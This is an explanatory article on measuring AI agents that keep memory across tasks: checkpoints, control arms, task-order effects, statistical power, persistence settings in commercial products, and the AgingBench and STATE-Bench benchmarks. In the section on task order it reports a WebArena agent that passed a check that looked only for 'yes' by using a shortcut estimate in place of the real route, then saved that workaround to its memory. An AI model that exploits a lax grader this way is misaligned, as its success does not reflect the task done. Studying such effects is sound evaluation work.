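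After all the runs had finished, the researchers loaded each saved version of the memory and gave the agent four attempts at each of the 86 tasks. The saved version stayed fixed during these attempts, although the agent could still track its progress within a task. With the starting memory, which contained no learned material, the agent succeeded in 54.07% of its attempts.

| Learning run | After round 1 | After round 2 | Last round tested |
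|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.08% | 65.99% | 65.99% (round 3) |
| B | 64.53% | 64.83% | 57.85% (round 4) |
| C | 64.53% | 71.51% | 63.37% (round 4) |

An evaluator who tested only the last version from run C would report a gain of about 9 points and miss an earlier version's gain of 17. The later fall of about 8 points may be partly chance, since the 95% interval for the difference between two tests of the identical starting memory ran from −7.0 to 7.3. The earlier version's score of 71.51% may also overestimate how well it would do on new tasks. If the evaluator picks that version because it did best on the 86 tasks, the same tasks have been used both to choose the memory and to test it. Choosing by the screening tasks avoids this problem, but a dozen tasks are too few to choose well, since two tests of the same memory on sets of that size could differ by more than 11 points.

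According to the logs, Run B's last score was low because the harness hadn't supplied the memory on any of the 86 tasks. The score is therefore weak evidence of what the memory contained.

The size of the gain also depends on how the tasks are divided. In the headline result, the model used in the learning runs rose 23.3 points, from 58.1% to 81.4%, across all 114 tasks, including the 28 used to build and screen the memory. On the untouched tasks, the versions that reached the agent gained between 9.0 and 17.4 points.

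### Thirty rewrites without feedback

Agents often tidy their own notes and skills without testing the new version. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) measured the effect of doing this repeatedly. They gave six models expert-written skills for the 87 tasks in SkillsBench. Each model rewrote each skill 30 times, with instructions to find problems and improve it. The models saw no tasks, results or scores between rewrites, and each version replaced the one before.

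The researchers then ran agents with the original skills and with the versions from rounds 1, 5, 10 and 30. The average loss was 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. The models followed different paths:

| Model | Change after round 1 | Change after round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −11.5 | −23.0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | −8.0 | −12.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | +2.3 | −11.5 |
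| Qwen3.7-Plus | −9.2 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −2.3 | −12.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | −13.8 | −10.3 |

These figures are noisy because they come from one attempt per task. MiMo's early gain, for example, is a difference of two tasks. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the full evaluation 16 times for GPT-5.6-Luna and four times for GPT-6.1-Sol. The round-30 skills scored below the originals every time, by an average of 13.2 points for GPT-5.6-Luna and 12.6 for GPT-6.1-Sol. GPT-5.6-Luna's loss in the table was nearly twice its average loss in the repeated runs.

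A final score alone would not have shown that the skills got worse, or when. GPT-5.6-Luna passed 26.7% of the tasks with its round-30 skills, which could simply mean that the tasks were hard, but the original skills scored 39.9%. The checkpoints in between show that, averaged over all the repeated runs, about two thirds of each model's loss came from the first rewrite. Limiting an agent to a few rewrites would therefore prevent only a small part of the loss. If the loss had built up evenly over the 30 rounds, the final score would have been the same, but that limit would have worked well.

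The saved versions also helped to explain the loss. Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topics without seeing the experts' text, and found that the models had mostly kept what they would have written anyway. Across three benchmarks, 84.2% of the experts' ideas that appeared in all ten of a model's own skills survived the 30 rewrites, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. On SkillsBench, restoring the lost ideas that the models never wrote themselves recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost.

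The study tests rewriting separately from the rest of an agent's learning. An agent that sees its tasks fail after a bad rewrite might undo the change, so these losses don't predict what would happen in a live stream of tasks with feedback.

Saving checkpoints lets the evaluator test them all at the same time. Guo and colleagues found that the same skill's pass rate shifted between batches run at different times, so they tested later changes alongside the original skill. In a live stream, the evaluator can't separate such shifts from learning, because early and late tasks must run at different times.

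### Control arms

A rise in success rate between two checkpoints shows that the agent improved, but not which part of the memory system was responsible. The evaluator can identify that part by running the same held-out tasks in four conditions, or arms. The success rates here are invented.

| Arm | What the agent has | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence off | No memory software and no instructions about memory | 40% |
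| Empty memory | The full memory software with nothing stored | 42% |
| Irrelevant memory | The same software with notes from unrelated work, as long as the agent's own | 39% |
| Own memory | The notes and skills it has accumulated | 51% |

In this example, the software and its instructions add 2 percentage points, perhaps because they encourage the agent to plan. The extra text then subtracts 3 points, and replacing irrelevant notes with the agent's own adds 12, so the buyer of the whole system gets a net gain of 11. An evaluator who compared only the agent's own memory with an empty one would measure a gain of 9 points and underestimate how useful the notes are.

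Yu and colleagues tested four models with and without their memory software, which held no learned content. Adding the software changed success by between −0.6 and 5.2 points, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. That result doesn't extend to every harness, since a blank skill file appeared to raise the score considerably in *EvoClawBench*'s small control experiment.

The empty-memory arm can also show that a memory has become worse than having none. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, the six models in Guo and colleagues' study averaged 89.7% with the original skills, 78.7% after 30 rewrites and 81.1% with no skill. Without the no-skill score, the rewritten skills would look weaker than the originals but still helpful.

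Irrelevant notes need to match the agent's own notes in length and in how the harness delivers them. In one of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, an agent succeeded on 83.6% of tasks when the harness supplied each skill as it was needed. Success fell to 65.6% when every turn included all the tool skills, which was below the 82.0% of an agent with no skills.

The irrelevant notes should also have the same format as the real ones. In *LifelongAgentBench*, adding a record of one past success raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on database tasks from 19% to 41%. Zheng and colleagues report that wrongly formatted answers were a common failure, so the record may have helped partly by showing what a valid answer looks like. Testing with an equally long record of an unrelated database task, in the same format, would separate that benefit from the benefit of useful experience.

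Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison by deleting nearly a quarter of each original skill in two ways. Deleting content that the model never wrote by itself lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average, while deleting content that it did write raised the rate by 0.6. Both deletions removed the same number of words, so length can't explain the difference.

These arms are harder to arrange in a live stream, where an empty memory starts to fill after the first task. To keep it empty, the evaluator has to reset the agent at every episode boundary. For the irrelevant arm, a second agent can work through an unrelated stream at the same pace, and the evaluator can swap in that agent's notes before each task. All arms should have the same tasks, order, number of attempts and limits on steps and tokens.

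### What freezing misses

A frozen-memory test can underrate an agent that would keep learning in use. Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of held-out tickets and has stopped improving. Agent B succeeds on 55%, but its success rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points with every ticket it handled in use. The frozen-memory test ranks A first, but over the next 200 tickets B would average about 65% while A stayed at 60%.

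Freezing also prevents an agent from correcting itself. If the company starts asking for a serial number instead of a photograph, an agent with frozen notes may ask for photographs on every ticket in the test. In real use, it might make that mistake once, read the complaint and change the note. A frozen-memory test can also overrate an agent that has excellent notes at the checkpoint but would spoil them with its next rewrite.

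To measure learning after the checkpoint, the evaluator can make two copies of the agent's memory. One stays frozen for every held-out task, and the other keeps updating as the agent works through the same tasks in sequence. If the agent scores 58% with the frozen copy and 66% with the live one, learning during the test added 8 percentage points. The evaluator then has to discard the live copy, because its notes now cover the held-out tasks. The live score also depends on task order, so the comparison needs several runs with the tasks in different random orders.

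## Task order, random variation and the number of runs

If an evaluator resets everything before each task, task order has no effect on the score. In a live-stream test, task order can have a large effect because each task starts with the memory that earlier tasks left. For example, the support agent could receive the same tickets in two different orders. If the cracked kettle comes first, the agent can start every later damage claim with the rule about photographs. If the first ticket is instead a purchase that it wrongly refunds in full, it may start later tickets with a note recommending full refunds.

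Model outputs vary, so two runs can diverge even when the task order is the same. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from WebArena's map site, where the agent had to check whether a university was within an hour's drive of an airport. The site didn't show a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the Haversine formula and estimated the driving time. The scoring program only checked for "yes" in the answer, so the agent passed and saved the workaround to memory. Whether the agent saved the formula in a given run seemed to be a matter of chance, but the earlier it did, the more often it retrieved the formula in later tasks.

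### The same web tasks in three orders

Ye, Li and colleagues tested two memory methods. Agent Workflow Memory turns successful episodes into short step-by-step workflows and puts all of them in the context. In their tests, ReasoningBank wrote lessons from both successes and failures and retrieved only the most relevant ones. GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories. When writing memories, it was told whether each task had passed.

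The experiments used 812 tasks from WebArena, 910 from VisualWebArena and 267 from SCUBA, a benchmark of customer-management software. Every experiment had three runs. The experiments on WebArena and VisualWebArena tried the default order, which follows the task numbers, and two random shuffles.

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
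| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the default task order but lost an average of 4.5 points in the shuffled orders. The gain could be noise (p = 0.23 with three runs, and 0.07 after three more). On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better in both shuffled orders than in the default order. With two other models on WebArena, one shuffle lowered ReasoningBank's score from 40.5% to 37.0% (GPT-OSS-120B) and from 51.0% to 48.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Both shuffled scores were below the model's score without memory.

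The default order may favor these methods because it tends to run from easy to hard. Ye, Li and colleagues plotted the no-memory agent's success rate over a moving window of 30 tasks. In two of their three plots, the rate started at about 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. They suggest that the benchmark writers began with simple tasks. An agent that starts with easy tasks can fill its memory with successful approaches before it needs them. This matters most for Agent Workflow Memory, which learns only from successes.

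The experiment doesn't prove that the easy start made the difference, because shuffling the tasks also separates similar ones. *LifeMem* (2026), which introduces another memory method, reports a score of 44.13 with GPT-4o-mini when tasks from the same scenario were grouped and 39.63 when tasks were in random order. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator could keep similar tasks together and arrange the groups from hard to easy.

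Another possible cause is that the websites kept changes from earlier tasks. If so, shuffling the tasks could also lower the no-memory agent's score. The published results for that agent cover only the default order, so running it in the shuffled orders would show whether its score drops.

Ye, Li and colleagues also tried to repair the memories, many of which recommended methods the agent couldn't use, such as calling an API when it had only a browser. They gave the memory writer the scoring criteria, error messages from the website and clearer instructions. ReasoningBank's score on the first shuffle rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% without memory. Scoring criteria can contain the expected answers, so giving them to the memory writer could also leak answers if similar tasks come later.

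### Five episodes and three different winners

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, changed only the order of five learning episodes in a simulated trading market, keeping the same episodes, model settings, random seeds and held-out tests. After the fifth episode, they froze each agent's memory and measured the agent's gain over one that had learned nothing.

The comparison covered three methods. Consolidated Memory activates a rule only after two episodes support it. SkillOpt keeps only the edits that raise its validation score. SkillBoost chooses among several revisions of a skill document and also rejects any that make too many earlier cases worse.

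| Method | Original order | Reversed | Another fixed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Memory | +0.48 | +2.36 | +2.36 | +1.73 |
| SkillOpt | +5.62 | −3.85 | +0.91 | +0.89 |
| SkillBoost | −0.21 | +5.89 | +0.62 | +2.10 |

Each method scored highest in one of the three task orders. An evaluator who used only the original order would have chosen SkillOpt, which had the lowest average. The averages don't establish a ranking either, because SkillBoost's average lead over SkillOpt is 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 4.6 calculated from the differences between the two methods in each order.

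The order also changed what the agents saved. Out of ten opportunities to update its skills, SkillOpt accepted four edits in the original order, three in the reversed order and two in the third. SkillBoost accepted four, three and five.

Some of the swings could still be due to chance. When Lin and colleagues tested one frozen SkillBoost memory 50 times on the same held-out episode, its gain had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. That is small compared with a swing of 6 or 9 points between orders, but it only includes chance variation during the test. An agent that went through the same order twice might save different skills each time. The comparison gives one result for each method and order, so it can't separate this variation from the effect of order.

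### Why 500 outcomes can be worth 46

The tasks in a run share a memory, so a bad note from the third of 100 tasks can lower the results of the next 97. Five such runs therefore don't provide 500 independent observations.

Attempts that share a faulty machine are correlated in the same way. The factor by which such correlation increases the variance of an average is called the design effect. If each run has m tasks and any two outcomes in the same run have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

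1 + (m−1)ρ

With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Five runs then give 500 outcomes but only as much information as 500/10.9, or about 46, independent ones. Adding runs helps much more than making each run longer:

| Test, with ρ = 0.1 | Outcomes | Design effect | Equivalent independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs of 100 tasks | 500 | 10.9 | 46 |
| 5 runs of 200 tasks | 1,000 | 20.9 | 48 |
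| 10 runs of 100 tasks | 1,000 | 10.9 | 92 |

The formula assumes that all runs have the same number of tasks, though *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the average is a reasonable substitute when the number varies. The formula also assumes that every pair of outcomes in a run is equally correlated, which is doubtful for an agent with memory because a note can't affect earlier tasks.

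The third assumption is that the runs are independent. An incomplete reset violates this assumption, as does using the same tasks in every run, because the agent tends to fail a hard task each time. More runs of the same 100 tasks can't remove the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks. If the evaluator only wants to know about those 100 tasks, the correlation between runs should exclude differences in task difficulty.

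The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. At a success rate of 50%, it would give the scores of whole runs a standard deviation of about 16 points, whereas most of the standard deviations Ye, Li and colleagues measured were between 1 and 4 points. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the standard deviation over six runs was 1.5 points without memory and 2.8 with ReasoningBank. The variance was therefore about 3.5 times as large with memory, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.014. This is a rough estimate from few runs, but it shows that even a small correlation can greatly increase the variance of scores over a long stream.

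*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory methods on three shuffled orders of the same tasks. With GPT-5.4 and a method called A-Mem, the score on 50 customer-service tasks averaged 50.0%, with a spread of ±36.2 points. If task outcomes were independent, the spread would be about 7 points. Most of the other spreads in the study were far smaller. The study ran each order only once, so it can't separate the effect of order from chance.

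The evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole runs. With five runs, a program draws five at random, allowing repeats, averages their scores, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty. Drawing individual tasks instead would ignore the correlation between tasks in the same run and make the result look too certain. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in memory that agents write for themselves, calls the design effect a rule of thumb and relies on resampling whole runs where the two methods disagree.

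But resampling needs enough groups to draw from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested it on coding results grouped by repository. The intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with eight repositories and never with one. Five runs are also few, so it is safer to treat each run's score as one observation and use the t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. If run scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval is the average ±7.5 points with three runs, ±3.7 with five and ±2.1 with ten.

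### Noise without memory between tasks

Scores vary considerably from run to run even when agents carry nothing from one task to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words) on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

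Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run the models introduce small differences. In two runs of one task at temperature zero, the agent's text was identical for 93 tokens. The agent then planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder and fixed the problem.

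Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs an evaluator needs. To detect a true difference of δ between two agents with 80% probability, each agent needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation of the run scores. With σ at 1.5 points, their median, a difference of 5 points takes two runs per agent, 2 points takes nine, and 1 point takes 36. If memory doubles σ, the evaluator needs four times as many.

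Ye, Li and colleagues found that memory often increases the spread. In their main experiment, the standard deviation was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, and more than 50% higher in 11. However, a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If memory had no effect on the spread, an increase of more than 50% would still appear in about 31% of such comparisons, or seven of the 24. In tests with other models, ReasoningBank increased the spread in seven of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

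A paired test of a coding agent shows how noise can look like a benefit from memory. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Passos Renor, 2026) studied memory within a task, so task order did not affect the results. When an agent's context fills up, the harness shortens it and the agent loses earlier findings. In one condition, the harness put a helper agent's latest finding back into the context. A small Gemma 4 model attempted every task with and without this reminder.

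| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 | 29 | 25 | +8.3 |
| Next 50 | 18 | 23 | −10.0 |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | −1.0 |

If the study had stopped after 48 tasks, the reminder would have looked promising, although the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for all 98 tasks runs from −8.3 to +6.3 points, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. The second set also ran on different hardware, which may have contributed to the reversal.

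Passos Renor measured the noise by running the no-memory agent twice on the first 48 tasks. Nine tasks (19%) were solved in one run but not the other. If a fraction d of n tasks changes between runs, the difference in solve rate between two runs has a standard error of about √(d/n), which is 6 percentage points for these 48 tasks. A test with 80% power can then detect only effects of about 18 points or more. With 98 tasks the limit is about 12 points, and detecting a 5-point effect would take nearly 600 tasks. This calculation treats tasks as independent, so it would underestimate the noise for an agent that carries memory between them.

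### Several orders, several runs

An evaluator who wants to compare memory methods can draw several random orders before testing begins and make several runs in each, starting every run from the same agent state and environment. Every method should get the same orders. Suppose the effect of order has a standard deviation of σₒ, and runs in the same order have a standard deviation of σᵣ. With K orders and R runs in each, the standard error of a method's average is

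√(σₒ²/K + σᵣ²/(KR))

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across task orders (σₒ) and 2 points across runs of the same order (σᵣ). Four orders with three runs each then give a standard error of 1.6 points, and twelve orders with one run each give 1.0. One order with 12 runs gives 3.1, but the evaluator would not notice the problem because the scores would agree closely. For a fixed number of runs, it is therefore better to use more orders, but without some repeated runs the evaluator can't tell an order effect from chance.

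*EASE* (2026) comes close to this design. It tested its memory method on six orders of the same 120 household tasks, starting each one with an empty memory, but ran each order only once.

The evaluator should publish the score and task order of every run. A company that deploys an agent gets one run, so it needs to know how bad a run can be as well as the average. The gap between the best and worst runs is a poor summary because it tends to grow with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap is about 50% larger with six runs than with three.

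Testing several task orders can also strengthen a conclusion. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested agents that try to predict the next step of a task. The best type of memory depended on the order on some of its six benchmarks, but the best type beat no memory in every order on all six.

The main objection to testing several task orders is cost. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) proposes a detailed evaluation of memory but uses one fixed order for most of its experiments, because each new order means repeating the entire learning process and every checkpoint test. For a small model, the cost can be manageable. Ye, Li and colleagues paid about $25 to run all 812 WebArena tasks without memory, and they expected memory to add little to that cost. Four orders with three runs each, for two memory methods and a baseline, would be 36 runs, or roughly $900. The same design could be unaffordable with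 a more expensive model.

An evaluator with a limited budget can use fewer tasks per run, since extra tasks add little information when outcomes are strongly correlated. But a shorter stream gives the agent less time to learn, so the test may miss benefits that appear late. If the budget covers only a few runs, the evaluator can still vary the task order between them and limit the claims to large differences.

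Another objection to shuffling is that the tasks in some deployments have a natural order. A coding agent may work through a project's bugs as they arrive, and a random shuffle could expose it to a later version of the code that helps it solve an earlier bug. In such cases the evaluator should keep the real order and repeat the run. This still tests only one sequence, and next month's bugs will arrive in a different order, so several real sequences from different projects or months would give a better estimate than one sequence or random shuffles.

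This defense doesn't cover a benchmark's default order, which may only reflect when someone wrote each task. If a company can choose which tickets its agent sees first, starting with easy ones may be sensible. That order is then part of the training procedure, and the score applies only to buyers who can also start with easy tickets.

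## Choosing persistence rules that match real use

Benchmark designers can choose any persistence rule, but if a score is meant to predict real use, the test has to copy the rule built into the product. For a support agent, that includes whether notes belong to one customer or to the whole company, and whether they last for a month or indefinitely.

### What persists in current products

ChatGPT keeps memory for each user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a new chat can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Saved memories are separate items that either the user or ChatGPT selected to keep. What ChatGPT retains from past chats can change as it reassesses what is useful.

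Claude saves memory by topic during the chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next chat already has the new date. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes one memory for the user's account and another for each project. Claude uses both inside a project, and what it saves there can also reach chats outside the project unless the user separates them.

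GitHub's Copilot agent stores facts about a repository, such as build commands and coding conventions, separately from each developer's preferences. Everyone who uses Copilot's memory in that repository shares the facts, but Copilot creates them only when someone with permission to change the code is using it. It stores each fact with a citation to the supporting code and checks that citation against the current branch before using the fact.

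OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps memories in files on the developer's computer. As of May 2026, memories were off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex writes them in the background once a conversation has been idle long enough. It recommends using AGENTS.md or other documentation in the repository for rules that must always apply.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people reach through messaging apps, is the least like a benchmark. Its *Session management* explains that, by default, all direct messages go into one session that never resets automatically. The software condenses older text as the context fills up. The agent also writes plain text files, which its *Memory overview* lists as a user profile, a long-term memory file and daily notes. A background process called dreaming, on by default, moves selected items into long-term memory.

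| Product and date of documentation | Scope of memory | Who or what adds to it | Expiry | What a new session starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | One user, or one project if the user chooses | The user and ChatGPT | None given | Access to memories, past chats, files and connected apps |
| Claude, November 2026 | One user, plus each project | The user and Claude | Only if an organization sets a retention period | Account memory, plus the project's memory inside a project |
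| GitHub Copilot, June 2026 | Facts shared across a repository; preferences private to a user | Copilot, during work by users with memory on; repository facts also require write access | 28 days without use | Facts that still match the code, plus the user's preferences |
| Codex, May 2026 | One user's files on one computer | Codex, in the background | None given | Existing memories, if the user has turned them on |
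| OpenClaw, November 2026 | One agent's workspace | The agent, its background process and its owner | None given for memory files | The profile and long-term memory; after a manual reset, also recent daily notes |

### Controls that don't reset the agent

Several of these products have controls that sound like an agent reset but leave memory behind.

| Action | What remains | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
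| Delete a chat in ChatGPT or Claude | Memories saved from that chat | Deleting those memories too |
| Turn off ChatGPT's memory | Past chats, which can supply new memories if the user turns memory on again | Deleting the chats, saved memories and files, and disconnecting apps |
| Pause Claude's memory | Every entry | Claude's "Reset memory" option, which also deletes project memories |
| Turn off Copilot's memory for a repository | Existing facts | Deleting the facts in GitHub's settings |
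| Ask Copilot to forget something | The memory, with a vote against it | Deleting it in GitHub's settings |
| Run OpenClaw's "memory reset" command | The memory files and sessions | Starting a new, empty installation |

GitHub introduced the repository switch in May 2026 (*Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026). Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* distinguishes voting against a memory from deleting it. OpenClaw's "forget" command removes only the entries the software can trace to chosen sessions, and OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* warns that this is not a general erasure. Claude's reset option also has a gap, because searching past chats is a separate feature with its own switch.

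Other controls are well suited to testing. A temporary chat in ChatGPT never creates or updates memories but can still read existing ones, which makes it close to a frozen-memory test. If the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting, the chat also ignores existing memories. Codex has separate settings for reading and generating memories. In Claude, a chat with memory turned off neither reads nor saves memory, but it stays in the history, so a later chat can find it by searching.

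These controls can change within months. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that turning memory off for an organization would permanently delete every member's entries. By late November, the same switch only stopped Claude from using and saving memory, and the old entries became usable again if an owner turned memory back on. A test script that relied on the switch to reset the agent would have stopped clearing its memory, without any error message. OpenClaw's default also changed, from starting a new session at 4 a.m. each day in July to having no automatic reset by November.

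### From deployment to persistence rule

The table turns four common deployments into rules for a test.

| Deployment | What persists between episodes | What resets between episodes | Where a new, empty memory begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant with per-user memory | Saved memories, past chats, files and connected accounts | The current conversation | Each simulated user |
| Coding agent in a lasting repository | The repository as the agent left it, its history, instruction files and the agent's notes | The conversation | Each repository, though a developer's preferences can carry over |
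| Support agent serving many customers | Order and ticket records, company rules, and notes on each customer | The conversation, along with access to other customers' notes | Each run of the whole ticket stream |
| Always-on personal agent | The conversation, memory files, accounts and scheduled jobs | Nothing, except that each scheduled job gets a fresh session | Each simulated owner |

For a coding agent, the rule works only if the tasks are different jobs done in sequence. If a bug were repeated, the agent could find the earlier fix in the repository's history. A developer's next task is usually a different bug, and reading the project's history is a normal part of fixing it.

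Restoring the repository can also disable a coding agent's memory by accident. Suppose Copilot saves a fact that cites a function it added in task 3. If the evaluator restores an older version of the code before task 4, the function will be gone, so Copilot won't use the fact and its memory will appear useless. Copilot's features also share memory. Its code reviewer can use a fact that its coding agent discovered, so a test of one feature may require resetting the other.

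Tests also run much faster than real work. Copilot deletes facts after 28 days without use, so a note about a release procedure that the team follows every six weeks would disappear before each release. A test that fits six weeks of tasks into an afternoon would keep the note throughout and overstate what memory adds. With Codex, a fast test could instead understate it. Codex waits until a conversation has been idle before generating memories, skips short sessions and can stop generating memories when the user is close to a usage limit. If the next task starts immediately, the lessons from the last one may not have reached memory yet. Evaluators can wait for these background updates, but they can't easily speed up a 28-day expiry period that runs on a company's servers.

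A support agent needs a rule for what its customers share. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages in one session, which suits a single owner but would let one person's private messages reach another when there are several users. For agents that several people can message, OpenClaw recommends a separate session for each combination of channel and sender. It can also link one person's accounts, so a customer who emails and later sends a chat message keeps the same history. Separate sessions keep the transcripts apart, but the long-term memory file belongs to the agent's workspace rather than to any one session, so the evaluator should plant a fact with one customer and check whether it reaches another through that file.

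For an always-on agent, the realistic test is a single long stream. Even restarting the software doesn't create a clean boundary, because OpenClaw resumes interrupted sessions and prompts the agent to check the state of its work. The sender also matters, because OpenClaw's dreaming process promotes only items that come from the owner or the agent. If the evaluator's messages arrive as a stranger's, the agent may learn less than it would from its owner.

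### AgingBench: reliability over 50 sessions

Memory can become less reliable as it accumulates. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured this with AgingBench, released in May 2026 and later updated with newer models. They generated histories for six kinds of assistant, including a personal planner and a software developer's helper. The main histories have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens each. In the first eight sessions, the simulated user states the facts that never change, and later sessions add similar facts about other people. In one history, the user is loyal to a cosmetics brand, and later sessions mention the brands that a neighbor, a roommate and a colleague prefer.

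The researchers froze the memory at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, asked questions, and then let the memory continue to change. They tested ten memory systems and six models, and a program compared each answer with the known value. A strong model that could see the full history answered 99% of the questions correctly, so bad questions caused few of the failures.

Zhu and colleagues measured four kinds of loss:

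- Compression is the share of facts missing from memory by session 50, because the system never saved them or dropped them in a rewrite.
- Interference is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory but compete with similar ones.
- Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an outdated value.
- Maintenance is the extra share of facts lost when the researchers replace the model that writes the memory, compared with a run in which they don't. They made the replacement at session 30.

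The table gives the losses, in percentage points, for five of the systems with GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG, which stores every exchange and searches them | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS, which builds topic summaries and a user profile | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| SimpleMem, which extracts short units of information | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
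| Self-managed, in which the model edits its own notebook | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Consolidating, which keeps the latest session and summarizes the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

A test that ended at session 8 would have favored the system that was less accurate by session 50. With GPT-6 Luna, Naive RAG correctly answered about 99% of the questions about unchanging facts at session 8, compared with 90% for the self-managed notebook. By session 50, Naive RAG had fallen to 62% and the notebook to 87%. A stronger model helped the notebook much more than it helped Naive RAG, where the search program decides which exchanges the model sees.

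A short test can also end before an agent suddenly loses much of its memory. In one history, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single update after session 24, leaving five. The deleted notes included the user's cosmetics brand, and the agent later answered with the roommate's brand.

A new model usually starts a benchmark with an empty memory, but a customer who upgrades keeps the memory that the old model wrote. Testing an upgrade therefore also requires starting the new model with a memory built by the previous version. In the maintenance results, notebooks that GPT-4o mini took over from GPT-6 Luna lost 18 points more than notebooks that stayed with Luna. Switching to a newer model can also do damage. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over the consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, the extra loss was 64 points.

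The decline is probably slower in ordinary use. The 50-session histories contain as much competing material as the 200-session ones, so it builds up about four times as fast. The consolidating system's summary was also limited to about 2% of the text it replaced, which helps explain its very large losses. On the other hand, Zhu and colleagues' main questions were direct requests for facts. Accuracy fell when they asked for work that depended on a fact, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist without being told the nutritionist's name.

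Zhu and colleagues rightly conclude that no memory system is best on all four measures, but decline wasn't inevitable. With Claude Haiku 5.5, neither SimpleMem nor the self-managed notebook lost more than 6 points on any measure. AgingBench tests only what the agent remembers, so its results don't include the damage that mistakes leave in files and databases.

### STATE-Bench and its unstated half

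AgingBench mostly tests recall, whereas STATE-Bench tests whether memory improves an agent's work. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* presents 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping. The agent talks to a simulated customer and follows a procedure, such as checking a booking, calculating a fee and asking for confirmation before making a change. If a task changes records, a program compares the final database with the correct one. For other tasks, a language model judges whether the agent followed the expected process.

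Microsoft runs each task five times and reports the average completion rate, pass^5 (the share of tasks that succeed in all five runs), the cost, and a rating of the customer's experience. GPT-5.1 without memory completed fewer than half of the tasks reliably, and only about 30% of travel tasks succeeded every time. If all the travel tasks were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 79% per run.

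Each task has its own prepared database, so the environment starts fresh. But developers connect their own memory systems, and Microsoft's introduction doesn't specify when the agent writes to memory or when the evaluator wipes it. Starting each run from a frozen copy of memory built on other tasks tests transfer, while carrying memory through all five runs of one task tests retries, so scores from the two setups aren't comparable.

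The choice also changes what pass^5 measures. Suppose an agent fails the first run, saves a useful lesson and passes the next four. Its average is 80%, but it scores zero on pass^5 for that task because pass^5 requires all five runs to pass. If memory is supposed to make the agent consistent, the fairest test gives it the same frozen memory before every run. Anyone publishing a STATE-Bench score with memory should say which of these procedures they used.

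### Comparable scores or realistic ones

The case for a full reset is that anyone can repeat the test, because the result doesn't depend on a history that nobody else has. This case is stronger because product defaults change quickly. A rule that matched OpenClaw in July was out of date by November.

The case for realistic persistence is that a full reset measures an agent that users have only on their first day. A benchmark that always starts from an empty notebook can't detect a notebook that deletes itself after session 24. It can also favor a memory system that works well only while there is little to search. Its scores can therefore be repeatable and still not measure what the buyer wants to know.

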